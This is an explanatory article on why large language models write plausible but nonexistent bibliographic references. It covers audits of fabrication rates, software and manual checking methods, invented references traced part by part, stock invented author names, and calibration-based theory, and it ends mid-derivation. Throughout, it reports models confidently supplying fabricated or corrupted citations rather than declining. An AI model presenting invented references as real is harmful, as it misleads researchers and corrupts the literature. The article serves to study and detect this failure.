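# Why language models generate plausible but nonexistent bibliographic references

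## References, how language models produce them, and how researchers check them

A bibliographic reference is a short record that lets a reader find a published work. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write references on request, but their lists often mix real works with works that do not exist. An invented reference looks like a real one, with authors, a title that suits the topic, a journal, a year and often an identifying code. Librarians and researchers call these hallucinated citations, ghost references or phantom references. The problem has persisted through several generations of models. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked models released between March 2023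 and May 2026 to supply it. They found no matching paper for 55.4% of the 24,518 responses, and for 35.3% of those from the five models first released in 2026.

### The parts of a reference

The bibliographic fields in a reference to a journal article are usually the authors, title, venue (the journal, conference or publisher in which the work appeared), year, volume, page numbers and DOI. A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a registered code that leads to one specific publication. The DOI Foundation's page *The Identifier* describes it as a prefix and a suffix separated by a slash, as in 10.1000/182. Publishers register DOIs through special agencies. When a reader enters a DOI in a web browser, the system resolves it, which means looking up the string and forwarding the reader to whatever it stands for, usually a web page.

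A patient reader can still find a paper from a slightly wrong title, but one wrong digit in a DOI makes the link fail or open a different publication. The same is true of the numbers that PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, gives to its entries. In tests by Topaz and colleagues, one model gave the exact title of a real study on cardiovascular fat tissue with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics.

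### How a model writes a reference

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge collection of text, which includes many papers with their reference lists. The model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, so that the model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. After pretraining, the model has no copy of those texts to consult. Any information it retained about a paper is stored in the weights, which researchers call parametric memory.

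A language model writes a reference one token at a time, without consulting a catalogue. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one of the likely ones and adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again. If the author names come first, they affect which title words are likely, and the names and title together affect which venue and year are likely. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a combination of tokens that go together in a research field, such as the author name Vaswani, the conference name NeurIPS and some of the field's vocabulary.

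The same procedure also produces correct references. If a reference appears many times in the same form in the training text, the most probable continuation can be that reference, word for word. This requires no special mechanism for copying citations. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, suggested that ChatGPT might try to recognise citations and copy them in some special way, because they reasoned that prediction alone should make every reference wrong.

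After pretraining, developers train the model further to follow instructions and give helpful answers. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, suggests that a model tuned for helpfulness may supply plausible references with little basis, while a model tuned for caution may decline or list fewer. Naser did not test this, but models do differ sharply in abstention, which is declining to give a reference when unsure. In tests by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 declined in 52.1% of its responses and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 14.9%. The other 24 models all declined in under 3%, and most never declined.

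Many chatbots can now search the web before they answer, so the model also has the text of the pages found. Without search, the model answers closed-book. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Aaron Tay (2025) compares this to asking a person to cite papers from memory.

### Correct, corrupted and fabricated references

The case studies of Xu and colleagues include an example of each outcome. Hendrycks and co-authors presented "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty" at the ICLR conference in 2020, and a reference with those details is correct. Sixteen later papers cite it as "Augmix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift". Such a reference is corrupted, meaning that a detail is wrong but a reader can still identify the real work. A paper at NeurIPS 2025 cites "Adaptive watermarking for source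 code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, in the *Journal of Software Engineering*, 2023. The details look ordinary, but no such article exists, so the reference is fabricated. The fabrication rate is the share of generated references that are fabricated.

Corrupted and fabricated references are not always as easy to tell apart as in these examples. A real title with invented authors could count as either. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, built a set of 2,526 references to test reference-checking software and sorted the faulty ones into 14 types, including complete inventions and real papers listed with the wrong conference or another paper's authors. When they changed how they counted inaccurate references to real works, a different checker ranked first. They add that conferences and journals have not agreed on a definition. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit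 of the computing-education literature, uses a strict one. It counts a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches find no publication record and the reference also contains demonstrably false information, which a missing author or venue does not satisfy.

### Checking by hand

The most careful way to establish that a work does not exist is to look for it where it should be. Walters and Wilder searched Google, Google Scholar, Amazon, PubMed, Scopus, the library catalogue WorldCat and publishers' own sites for each of 636 references. They accepted a work as real if they found a match or near-match for both title and authors, and they treated a wrong journal name as an error in a reference to a real work. Before they called an article fabricated, they browsed the journal issue in which it should have appeared. This last step is important because an issue's table of contents is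 a complete list of its articles, which a database may not have.

Checking references by hand is slow. Xu and colleagues needed sixteen research assistants and about a month to check 2,530 suspect references from published papers. Researchers therefore use software for most of the checking in studies with tens of thousands of references.

### Matching by software, and its errors

A typical program splits each reference into fields and sends the title or DOI to one or more databases. The common ones are Crossref (which holds the records publishers deposit with their DOIs), the free indexes OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, and Google Scholar. The program then measures how closely the best candidate resembles the reference and compares the result with a cut-off. The order of the steps varies. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) starts with the DOI if there is one. Otherwise, it searches by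 title and ranks ten candidates by title, first author and year. It passes doubtful cases to a language model with web search.

A reference that matches no database record may still be real. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from scientific papers against Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and 4.9% found no match. Many of these were news items and other non-academic sources, or had titles that the software had extracted badly. After the researchers removed the non-academic sources and repaired the titles, the unmatched share fell to 1.54%, before any search in Google Scholar. A steady fraction of references had gone unmatched before chatbots existed, so they counted only the excess over that baseline as hallucinated.

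The reliability of a "no match" result also depends on where the references come from. Xu and colleagues ran the same program, with the same cut-off, on references written by language models and on references in published papers. For the model-written references, a manual check of 400 "no match" results confirmed 392. In the published papers, the program flagged 2,530 references, of which only 739 were invalid, while 1,301 were real works and 490 were non-academic sources. Published reference lists contain few fabrications, so most of the references a program flags there are ordinary glitches.

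Software can also accept a work that does not exist. When Google Scholar finds a reference in a paper's bibliography and cannot match it to a document, it may still create an entry for it, labelled as a citation. Tay warns that these entries accumulate citation counts and come to look like real papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues accept a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it. This rule is reasonable for producing a cautious lower estimate, but it will accept any nonexistent work whose reference enough authors have copied.

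Language models used as checkers still face a trade-off between catching faulty references and wrongly flagging valid ones. In tests by Kim and colleagues, a program that only tried each DOI caught 21.8% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the valid ones. GPT-5.1 with access to three databases caught 96.7% but also flagged 47.8% of the valid ones, because it tended to flag a reference whenever a single lookup found nothing. Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem when fabrications are rare. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working without lookups, caught 47.6% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 5% of the valid ones. In a batch of 1,000 references of which ten were faulty, it would catch about five of the ten and wrongly flag about fifty valid references.

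Some studies keep a middle category for doubtful cases. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, label a reference "existing" if it scores at least 0.85 on a weighted similarity scale, "fabricated" if it scores below 0.60, and "unresolved" in between. Their program and human checkers agreed on 75 of 100 sampled references, and most disagreements involved unresolved ones. Of the 35 unresolved references, the checkers judged 16 fabricated and 4 real, and could not settle the other 15. In nearly all test conditions, between 36% and 61% of references were unresolved, so a study that allows only yes-or-no labels has to classify a very large group of doubtful references as either real or fabricated.

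### Two large audits of model-written references

Naser tested ten mostly small and mid-sized models from six developers on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and language technology and AI. For each topic, Naser asked every model for seminal papers three times and for recent papers three times. The instructions were to list at least eight papers and to cite only those the model was confident exist. The models produced 69,557 references in all.

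For every reference, software searched Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar and gave the best candidate a score:

score = 100 × (0.6 × title + 0.2 × authors + 0.2 × year)

Each component runs from 0 to 1. The title component is the number of words that the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. A score of 80 or more is a "confirmed" match, and 65 to 79 is a "probable" one. For the main results, Naser counts every reference that scores below 80 as hallucinated, which gives rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates include corrupted references as well as fabricated ones.

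In a further condition, the models chose five papers from a list that Naser supplied instead of recalling them, and the total seems to include references from that condition. The hallucination rate was 74.1% for recent papers and 55.0% for seminal ones, but only 41.7% across all 69,557 references. The overall rate could not be lower than both unless it included other references, which probably came from the supplied lists. If so, the overall rates understate how often these models hallucinate references when they work from memory alone.

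The other problem concerns the control condition, in which the models were told to explain the same topics without citing any papers. They produced no references in 3,030 responses, and Naser concludes that requests for citations induce the hallucination and that it is not intrinsic to the models. But this result shows that the models followed the instruction. The experiment did not test whether they would have cited papers without being asked.

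In the other audit, GhostCite, Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science, in batches of 10, 20 or 30. They required exactly that number and forbade empty answers. In half of the runs, they turned on web search and step-by-step reasoning through a third-party service, though they caution that this may not have activated the developers' full search tools. They extracted 331,809 usable references and looked for them in the computer science index DBLP, in Google Scholar and on the open web.

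GhostCite compares only titles. It calculates the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into another, and converts it into a similarity between 0 and 1. A reference counts as valid if its best match exceeds 0.9, which allows a difference of a word or two in a long title. The researchers justify the cut-off by reporting that only 0.4% of references from real papers scored 0.9 or lower, compared with 50.29% of those that models wrote. The share of invalid references ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan.

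### How the cut-off moves the result

Naser also recalculated the rates with the cut-off at 65, so that probable matches count as real. The table gives the percentage of references counted as hallucinated under each cut-off, along with the GhostCite figures for the two models both audits tested.

| Model | Naser, cut-off 80 | Naser, cut-off 65 | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4 | 9.3 | – |
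| GPT-5-nano | 23.3 | 17.8 | – |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9 | 14.0 | 14.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5 | 11.8 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3 | 16.7 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8 | 22.8 | – |

GPT-4o-mini's hallucination rate drops from 45.3% to 16.7% for the same references when the cut-off score for counting a reference as real is lowered. For example, suppose a reference points to a real paper with a ten-word title and lists all the authors correctly, but gets one title word and the year wrong. The two titles share nine of eleven distinct words, which earns 49 points, and the correct authors earn 20. If a wrong year earns nothing, the total is 69, so the reference counts as hallucinated at a cut-off of 80 but real at 65.

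The lower figures are probably closer to the share of references whose works do not exist. A language model with web search checked 75 probable matches and found 71 to be genuine, as were 8 of 75 references with no acceptable match. These counts call for some caution because the checker was a language model. Across all ten models, 58.3% of the references that Naser counts as hallucinated at 80 were probable matches, so most of the references counted are likely to be corrupted references to real papers. Excluding the probable matches lowers the overall rate from 41.7% to 17.4%.

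### Why rates from different studies do not form a ranking

Checking methods can classify the same reference differently. One example is a reference with the exact title of a real paper but the wrong authors and a year that is off by five. GhostCite counts it as valid. In Naser's audit it scores 60 and is classed as hallucinated under either cut-off. Zhao, Tang and Qian's formula gives half credit for a year that is off by one but none for a larger error, so the reference scores between 0.60 and 0.65 and is classed as unresolved. Topaz and colleagues would call it verifiable if its DOI or PubMed number leads to the paper, and a partial match if not. Under a literal reading of Walters and Wilder's rule, which requires both authors and title to match, it is fabricated. *Hallucination Detector* (2026), an online checking tool, scores references out of 100, as Naser's audit does, but uses different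 cut-offs, 80 and 60.

Fabrication rates are also hard to compare because some models decline more requests than others. In the study by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2% of all responses, but it declined about half of the requests. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined, fabricated 13.0%, so it did better than Opus 4.8 only if refusals are excluded.

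Results also depend on what the prompt asks for. Supplying one reference for a gap in a biomedical passage is a different task from supplying thirty on computer graphics, and a prompt that forbids an empty answer rules out the most honest one. The results for DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick show the combined effect of such choices. DeepSeek does better by about 32 percentage points in GhostCite but by fewer than 5 in Naser's main results, and at the lower cut-off Llama does slightly better. A difference between two models, fields or prompts is most informative when one study measured both sides with the same rule, though even then it may depend on the cut-off.

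### Nonexistent references before chatbots

People were citing works that do not exist long before 2022. The best-known case is "The art of writing a scientific article", by Van der Geer and two co-authors, which the publisher Elsevier made up to show authors how to format a reference. In *The mystery of the phantom reference*, Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017) found nearly 400 papers that cited it. Most were conference papers, whose authors had probably filled in a template and forgotten to delete the sample. Two years later Harzing counted more than 500 citations.

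Other nonexistent references came from confusing real papers. Dubin (2004), in *The Most Influential Paper Gerard Salton Never Wrote*, traced the history of "A Vector Space Model for Information Retrieval", an often-cited 1975 overview that does not exist. A University of Illinois summary of the research explains the citations as a mixture of two real articles from that year. Such errors then persist through copying. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, studied misprints in references to famous papers and found the same ones repeatedly, which suggests that authors were copying references from each other's lists without opening the paper. The wrong AugMix title probably spread partly because the citation button on the reviewing site OpenReview returned it.

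Tay doubts that models merely repeat phantom references from their training text, because such references are far too rare there to have much influence, but knows of no direct test. A result from Topaz and colleagues also supports this doubt. Fifty of their passages had been published with a fabricated reference. The models almost never reproduced it, and when they fabricated a reference for the same gap, it was generally a different one. This result does not settle the matter, because a model whose training ended before those papers appeared could not have copied their references.

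## What invented references are made of

Models seldom seem to copy phantom references whole, so they must assemble most invented references from other material, much of it real. Researchers who trace an invented reference part by part often find a real surname, half of a real title or a real journal.

### One invention, part by part

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. One answer cited a nonexistent article titled "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" (CLV is customer lifetime value). It listed the authors as Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora, and placed the article in the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*, volume 12, issue 1, pages 1–10, 2010.

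Niimi traced several parts. Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan are real researchers who wrote a 2007 article with Vijay Mahajan about the emotions that practical and pleasurable product features arouse. GPT-4.1 got their surnames right but their initials wrong. The words "RFM and CLV: Using" begin the title of a 2005 article by Fader, Hardie and Lee, "RFM and CLV: Using Iso-Value Curves for Customer Base Analysis". The journal is real too. Niimi gives no source for Sciandra and Sikora, and treats the rest of the title and the numbers as fictitious.

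The year, volume, issue and page range the model gave do fit each other and the journal, however, even though no such article exists there. A real article that Niimi cites from the same journal appeared in volume 14, issue 4, in 2013. If the journal published one volume of four issues a year, volume 12, issue 1 would fall in 2010 or early 2011. A first issue would also normally begin on page 1. Token-by-token writing would produce this kind of agreement.

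Tracing a common phrase back to a real publication doesn't prove that the model learned it there, because anyone who looks for such a phrase will find some publication that contains it. The two surnames are better evidence than the phrase "customer data", because few marketing articles have both a Chitturi and a Raghunathan among their authors.

### When famous papers merge

Another of Niimi's examples concerns generative adversarial networks, pairs of neural networks that developers train against each other, often to produce images. Ian Goodfellow and seven co-authors introduced them in a 2014 conference paper, "Generative adversarial nets". The same group published "Generative adversarial networks" in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* in 2020. GPT-4.1 cited a work called "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which it attributed to seven of the eight authors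 and to *Communications of the ACM*, volume 66, 2023.

The start of this title matches the 2014 paper, and the venue matches the 2020 article. Niimi compares the subtitle to the wording of survey papers about GANs. It is also the exact subtitle of a well-known 2013 survey, "Representation Learning: A Review and New Perspectives", whose authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the eight. Here too the invented volume and year are consistent, since volume 63 of the magazine appeared in 2020, which puts volume 66 in 2023.

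Niimi scored this reference as partially hallucinated and matched it to the 2020 article. GhostCite's title-only rule would reject that match because it requires a similarity above 0.9, and the invented title scores only about 0.5 against either of Goodfellow's titles. The example is a borderline case between a corrupted reference and a fabricated one.

A lack of training text is unlikely to have caused this error, since the 2020 article alone had 19,612 citations. Niimi calls the effect memory interference, in which the model mixes up the details of highly cited papers with similar titles, authors and subjects. Token prediction could cause this. After Goodfellow's name and the words "Generative Adversarial", the training text contains several common continuations, including "Nets", "Networks" and the subtitles of surveys. Each word the model adds can be likely even if the complete sequence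 doesn't match any paper.

Niimi compares this to a Hopfield network, a simple mathematical model of memory. The network stores patterns as low points in a landscape. Given a partial or noisy pattern, it moves downhill until it settles in the nearest low point, normally the stored pattern that the input most resembles. If two stored patterns are very similar, their low points can merge into one that corresponds to a blend of both, which physicists call a spurious attractor.

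The comparison has some mathematical basis. Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that attention, the operation by which a modern language model combines information from different parts of a text, has the same form as one step of a newer type of Hopfield network:

new state = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where wᵢ = exp(βsᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βsⱼ)

Here each x is a stored pattern, s is its similarity to the current state, and β controls how strongly the best match dominates. If one pattern matches far better than the rest, its weight is close to 1 and the network returns it almost unchanged. If two patterns match equally well and the others poorly, those two each have a weight of about one half, and the result lies midway between them.

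Niimi offers this only as a conceptual analogy and made no measurements inside GPT-4.1. The comparison is also incomplete, because attention normally blends representations of the text the model is currently processing, and Goodfellow's papers are not in that text when a model answers closed-book. The equation does not describe how a model's weights store a bibliographic record.

### Distortion or invention

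These two examples combine real and invented parts, but they don't show how common such mixtures are. Of all 100 references that Niimi checked, 68 pointed to a real paper with some detail wrong and 17 matched no known paper. Naser's larger sample consists of the 29,028 references that scored below 80 out of 100 in the audit of ten models. The table sorts them by their best match in the databases. Its last column leaves out the probable matches.

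| Naser's class | Match score | Share of unmatched references (%) | Share without probable matches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable real | 65–79 | 58.3 | – |
| Near miss | 50–64 | 31 | 74 |
| Distant chimera | 30–49 | 4.7 | 11 |
| Fabrication | below 30 | 6.0 | 14 |

Naser concludes that fabricated references come mainly from distortion rather than invention. The largest class, probable matches, is weak support for this claim because nearly all of those in Naser's validation sample were real papers. Near misses make up about three quarters of the remainder, but they include very different errors. A reference with a real paper's exact title but the wrong authors and year scores 60, and a patient reader can trace it to that paper. A reference with the right authors and year also scores 60 if its ten-word title shares only five words with a real ten-word title, though the reader may not be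 able to trace it to a real paper.

The 6.0% for fabrication probably also understates pure invention. Suppose a model invents the authors and a ten-word title, and the databases contain a ten-word title from the same year that shares three ordinary words with it. The two titles have 17 distinct words between them, so the shared words add about 11 points and the year adds 20. With a total of 31, the reference counts as a distant chimera rather than a fabrication, even though nothing else in it matches.

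GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had a different pattern of errors from the other models. Distant chimeras made up 37% and 29% of their unmatched references, respectively, compared with 1–3% for nearly every other model. Distant chimeras were also more common as a share of everything the two models cited, at about 4% and 7%. For a model in the 1–3% group, that figure would be below 2% even with the highest error rate in the audit. The difference therefore doesn't just reflect fewer small mistakes, although probable matches account for only 18% and 23% of the two models' unmatched references. Naser suggests that the newer OpenAI models hallucinate through a different mechanism. They may instead cite more reports and other works that the three databases cover poorly. The validation results are not broken down by model, so they can't rule this out.

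Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, examined 100 references from papers accepted at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. The detection company GPTZero had flagged these references, and its staff had judged them to be probable hallucinations. Ansari classed most of them, 66, as total fabrications, with no overlap with any real work, and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. Four had a working identifier that belongs to a different paper, two contained unfilled placeholders such as "Firstname Lastname", and one had a plausible but nonexistent title.

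In practice, the first category, total fabrication, includes references with some real details. One is an article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe" in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*, which is a real journal. Another reference has an invented title and authors but a valid preprint number, which belongs to an unrelated paper. Ansari recorded this kind of mismatch as a secondary fault in 29 of the 100 references, usually alongside total fabrication or mixed details.

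Ansari also reports that all 100 references had more than one fault. This result was almost certain, because Ansari gave each reference both a primary and a secondary category. The most common secondary category, with 63 references, was a plausible title on the right subject, which nearly any invented reference has. The finding that several fields are usually wrong together is still credible, because it is true by definition for a total fabrication, and many of the mixed references also have several errors.

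Part of the disagreement with Naser comes from selection. GPTZero's tool looks for references it cannot verify, so a real paper with one wrong word in its title is less likely to enter Ansari's sample than Naser's. The results also depend on how hard a researcher tries to trace the parts. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, examined 50 survey papers on language models and identified 13 fabricated references. İlter traced nine to real works and could not trace the other four.

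İlter calls the nine references chimeric, meaning that their parts are individually plausible and partly real but together describe a publication that does not exist. One cites "ContrastiveMix" as a long paper by Lin, Chen and Liu on understanding spoken language at the NAACL 2024 conference. The real ContrastiveMix is a short paper by Do, Lee and Hwang on searching for information across languages, from the same conference. Another reference gives the correct preprint number for the Self-Refine paper but has an invented author list and adds "with GPT-4" to the title. Such a reference is arguably corrupted, since the number leads to the real work.

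Thirteen references are too few for a reliable percentage, and eleven of them came from two papers. The result still shows how a chimera can pass for a total fabrication. Five of the nine had titles so altered that İlter's second automated search did not find the original. Ansari might have classed some of the 66 total fabrications as mixed if Ansari had searched for the origin of every acronym and phrase.

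Any part of an invented reference can be real. In the RFM example, the model joined real surnames to a false title. *Testing Our Foundations* describes a computing-education reference with a real title and conference but entirely wrong authors. Everyone listed was a prominent computing-education researcher. The reference also gave 974 as its first page, but no paper in those proceedings starts there.

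Models therefore seem to make small errors in real references more often than they invent references. Invented references that include real parts are clearly common, but estimates of their share depend too much on the scoring rule and the search to show whether they are the majority.

### Stock names

Some invented authors have ordinary names. Xu and colleagues treat the names "Alex Brown" and "James Wilson", credited with the watermarking article cited in a NeurIPS paper, as a sign that a language model wrote the reference. İlter found two real AI systems attributed to "Smith, George; Huang, Lisa" and "Johnson, Peter; Davis, Emily". In another paper, the same two invented co-authors appeared in two references. Such repetition is stronger evidence than an ordinary name, because many real researchers have ordinary names.

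Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, studied invented names on a larger scale. They gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 real papers and asked for the authors. They counted any name missing from the paper's author list as fabricated, so some of these names may belong to real researchers. They then used a program that estimated each name's ethnic origin from the surname. When they counted every occurrence of a fabricated name, the ethnic mix was close to that of the dataset. For example, 17.3% of the fabricated names were Chinese, compared with 16.2% in the dataset. When they counted each distinct name only once, English and other Western names were about 1.5 times as common as expected, while Russian and French names were rarer than expected. They conclude that for some groups the models use a smaller range of names than the literature contains.

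The models also lengthened short author lists. They gave an average of 2.5 names for papers with a single author, 2.3 of them wrong, and 10.0 names for papers with eleven or more authors.

The best-documented stock names come from requests for fiction. In *The Ghost Couple*, a preprint from the Samsung AI Center in Warsaw and the University of Warsaw, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked models to invent experts, with 30 prompts in each set. When asked for one expert, Claude Sonnet 4 used the name Elena Vasquez in about two thirds of its responses, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in 93%. The most frequent name from the GPT models, Elara Voss, reached 23%. These frequencies change between versions, and Elena Vasquez appeared in only 6% of responses from the later Claude Sonnet 4.6.

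Brzozowski and Chung also argue that models invent fixed pairs of names, such as Elena Vasquez with Marcus Chen, far more often than chance would produce, but their data support a weaker claim. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 for two experts, Vasquez appeared in 60% of responses, Chen in 30% and both in 23%. If the two names were independent, both would appear in 18%, a difference of one or two responses out of 30. For Claude Opus 4, the pair appeared in 20% of responses, compared with about 10% if the names were independent. That excess is clearer but still amounts to only three responses.

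The same names also appear in academic databases. In CERN's Zenodo repository, Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records presented as articles from two journals with no entry in Crossref. The stated publication dates run from 2020 to 2023, but Zenodo registered the DOIs for 99% of the records in March and April 2026. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 records, although the researchers searched by journal, not by name. None of the other frequent authors had a stock name from the researchers' tests of the models.

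These names appear as authors on uploaded records, not in reference lists, and asking a model for a fictional scientist is different from asking it for a real paper. The study therefore does not show that models put Elena Vasquez into references, but it does reveal a new difficulty in checking them, because a reference to one of these records would have a working DOI with matching details.

### The same parts from different processes

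The parts of an invented reference are easiest to trace when they come from the prompt. The prompts in the GhostCite tests included a few example papers. All the references that Grok 4 produced for artificial intelligence were invalid, and Xu and colleagues checked them by hand and found that most combined pieces of those examples. For closed-book references such as the RFM one, nobody outside the developer can inspect the training text, so the proposed sources remain guesses.

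Even when the source of a piece is known, we cannot tell how the model combined the pieces. Ansari infers from the many total fabrications that models predict tokens rather than retrieve and alter real records. Naser infers from the near misses that models partly retrieve records and reconstruct them badly. Token prediction can produce an exact copy, a near miss or a complete invention, so the finished reference does not show how much of a real record was available in the weights.

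Errors in published references may not have come from a model. İlter points out that an author who writes references from memory, or reference software with faulty data, could produce some of the same mixtures. Ansari reports that one of the 100 references, to a nonexistent paper called "Neuralrgb-d", had appeared in the first version of an earlier preprint, whose authors later corrected it. Ansari suggests that a model learned the false reference from that preprint. The NeurIPS authors could also have copied it themselves, or two models could have produced it separately.

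A model that gives a wrong name may still have learned the right one. When Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-4o who wrote papers with at most two citations, it almost never answered correctly. They then showed it four author lists for each paper and asked it to choose the correct one. Its accuracy was 79% after correction for guessing. Some of this success may have come from clues in the names, because accuracy fell when the false lists included a real collaborator of the first author. Even then, accuracy stayed well above chance.

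## Theory of why training on text leads to invented references

Theorists cannot tell from a reference how the model produced it, so they start with what training rewards and work out which errors should follow.

### A reference as a chain of probabilities

The probability that a model writes a particular reference is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each one depending on the parts before it:

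P(reference) = P(authors) × P(title | authors) × P(venue | authors, title) × P(year | authors, title, venue) × …

The vertical bar means "given". A model works with tokens, not whole fields, but the rule is the same.

Suppose the training text contains references to only four papers, all made up for this example, and cites each of them 25 times.

| Author | Title | Journal |
|---|---|---|
| Moreno | Carbon storage in restored wetlands: a field survey | Field Ecology |
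| Moreno | Plant diversity in coastal meadows: a ten-year trial | Long-Term Ecology |
| Haddad | Carbon storage in coastal meadows: a field survey | Field Ecology |
| Haddad | Plant diversity in restored wetlands: a ten-year trial | Long-Term Ecology |

Now take a very simple model that splits each title into three parts (subject, place and type of study) and chooses each part by looking only at the part just before it. It starts with Moreno half the time. Half of Moreno's citations are to a paper on carbon storage, half of the carbon papers concern restored wetlands, and half of the wetland papers are ten-year trials. All the ten-year trials appeared in *Long-Term Ecology*. The probability of this path is

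1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/16

The result is a reference to a paper by Moreno called "Carbon storage in restored wetlands: a ten-year trial", which does not exist. Each step in writing it had a probability of at least one half. The model can write sixteen references, all equally likely, so it is as likely to write this one as any of the four real ones. Of the sixteen, four are correct, four give a real title to the wrong author, and eight have a title that no paper has. So a quarter of the model's references are corrupted and half are fabricated, although its training data contained no errors.

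The model goes wrong because both carbon papers were field surveys, but it no longer considers the subject when it chooses the type of study. A model that considered all the earlier parts would give each real paper a probability of 1/4 and write nothing else, so writing one piece at a time is not enough to cause inventions. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, make the general point that any set of probabilities for whole documents can be rewritten as a chain of next-word probabilities without changing the output. They acknowledge that a real model, with limited computation, might still write an opening that has no true completion.

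Modern language models do use all the earlier tokens, but they can't store separate probabilities for every possible opening, so they generalise from similar ones. This is also how they write sensible sentences that nobody has written before. When a model generalises across papers that share an author or a topic, it can mix them up much as the wetland model does.

### Regular and arbitrary parts

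Generalising works well where there is a pattern. Kalai and Vempala distinguish systematic facts, which follow from rules (such as 572 being less than 120,523), from arbitrary facts, which a reader can't infer from anything else (such as where somebody ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday). They class references as arbitrary, but some parts of a reference are much more predictable than others. The format hardly varies, the topic suggests many of the title words, and the topic and authors together narrow down the journal. The volume follows from the year if the model has learned how the journal numbers its volumes, which would explain why the years and volumes agreed in the two invented references that Niimi analysed. The model has almost nothing from which to predict the page numbers.

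Parts of a DOI can be predictable even when the whole is not. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, has the DOI 10.1038/s41586-026-10549-w. The prefix 10.1038 belongs to the publisher, s41586 stands for the journal and 026 for the year. A model could learn these parts from other *Nature* papers, but it would have to remember the last five digits and the letter. If it treated every five-digit number as equally likely, it would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting the digits right.

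When a model doesn't know a number in a reference, it will usually write some digits anyway, because published references don't break off where the writer has forgotten a number. Kalai and Vempala make a similar point about sentences that end with "actually never mind, I have no idea". Such endings are rare in training text, so a model trained to predict that text will rarely produce them.

This distinction explains a wrong DOI on a real paper more easily than it explains a nonexistent paper, because the title normally appears wherever anyone cites the paper. A theory of invented titles has to explain why a model would fail to learn a record it has seen.

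### Calibration and facts seen only once

Kalai and Vempala's best-known result concerns facts that barely appear in the training text. It depends on calibration, which means that a predictor's stated probabilities match what happens. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to the information a language model produces, however it is worded. If the model is calibrated, statements that it produces with about the same probability also have that probability, on average, in the kind of text it learned from.

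Pretraining pushes models towards calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that if a model gave one group of statements too much probability overall, scaling down those probabilities would improve its predictions, so training would not yet have reached its best point.

The theory also uses the Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and was published by I. J. Good in 1953. It estimates the chance that the next item drawn will be one that the sample has missed. Suppose a sample of ten citations contains paper A four times, paper B three times, and papers C, D and E once each. The estimated chance that the next citation is to a paper outside the sample is the share of citations in the sample that are to papers cited only once, or 3/10. This is because if one of the ten citations is removed at random, the other nine will lack that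 paper only if it was C, D or E, which happens three times in ten.

Suppose that 20% of the facts in a model's training text occur only once. By the same estimate, about 20% of the facts in any further text of that kind would be new to the model. Roughly 20% of a calibrated model's output must therefore be statements that its training text did not contain. If the facts are arbitrary, the training text provides no basis for telling which of these unseen statements are true, and because the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, nearly all of that 20% is false.

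In the simplest version of the theorem, each training document contains at most one fact, all the facts are true, and the unseen statements are equally plausible. With a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. Suppose there are a million documents and 200,000 facts that appear once, so that M is 0.20. Let the miscalibration be 0.03, and let there be 100,000 possible falsehoods for every fact. The bound is then

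0.20 − 0.03 − 0.003 − 0.007 = 0.16

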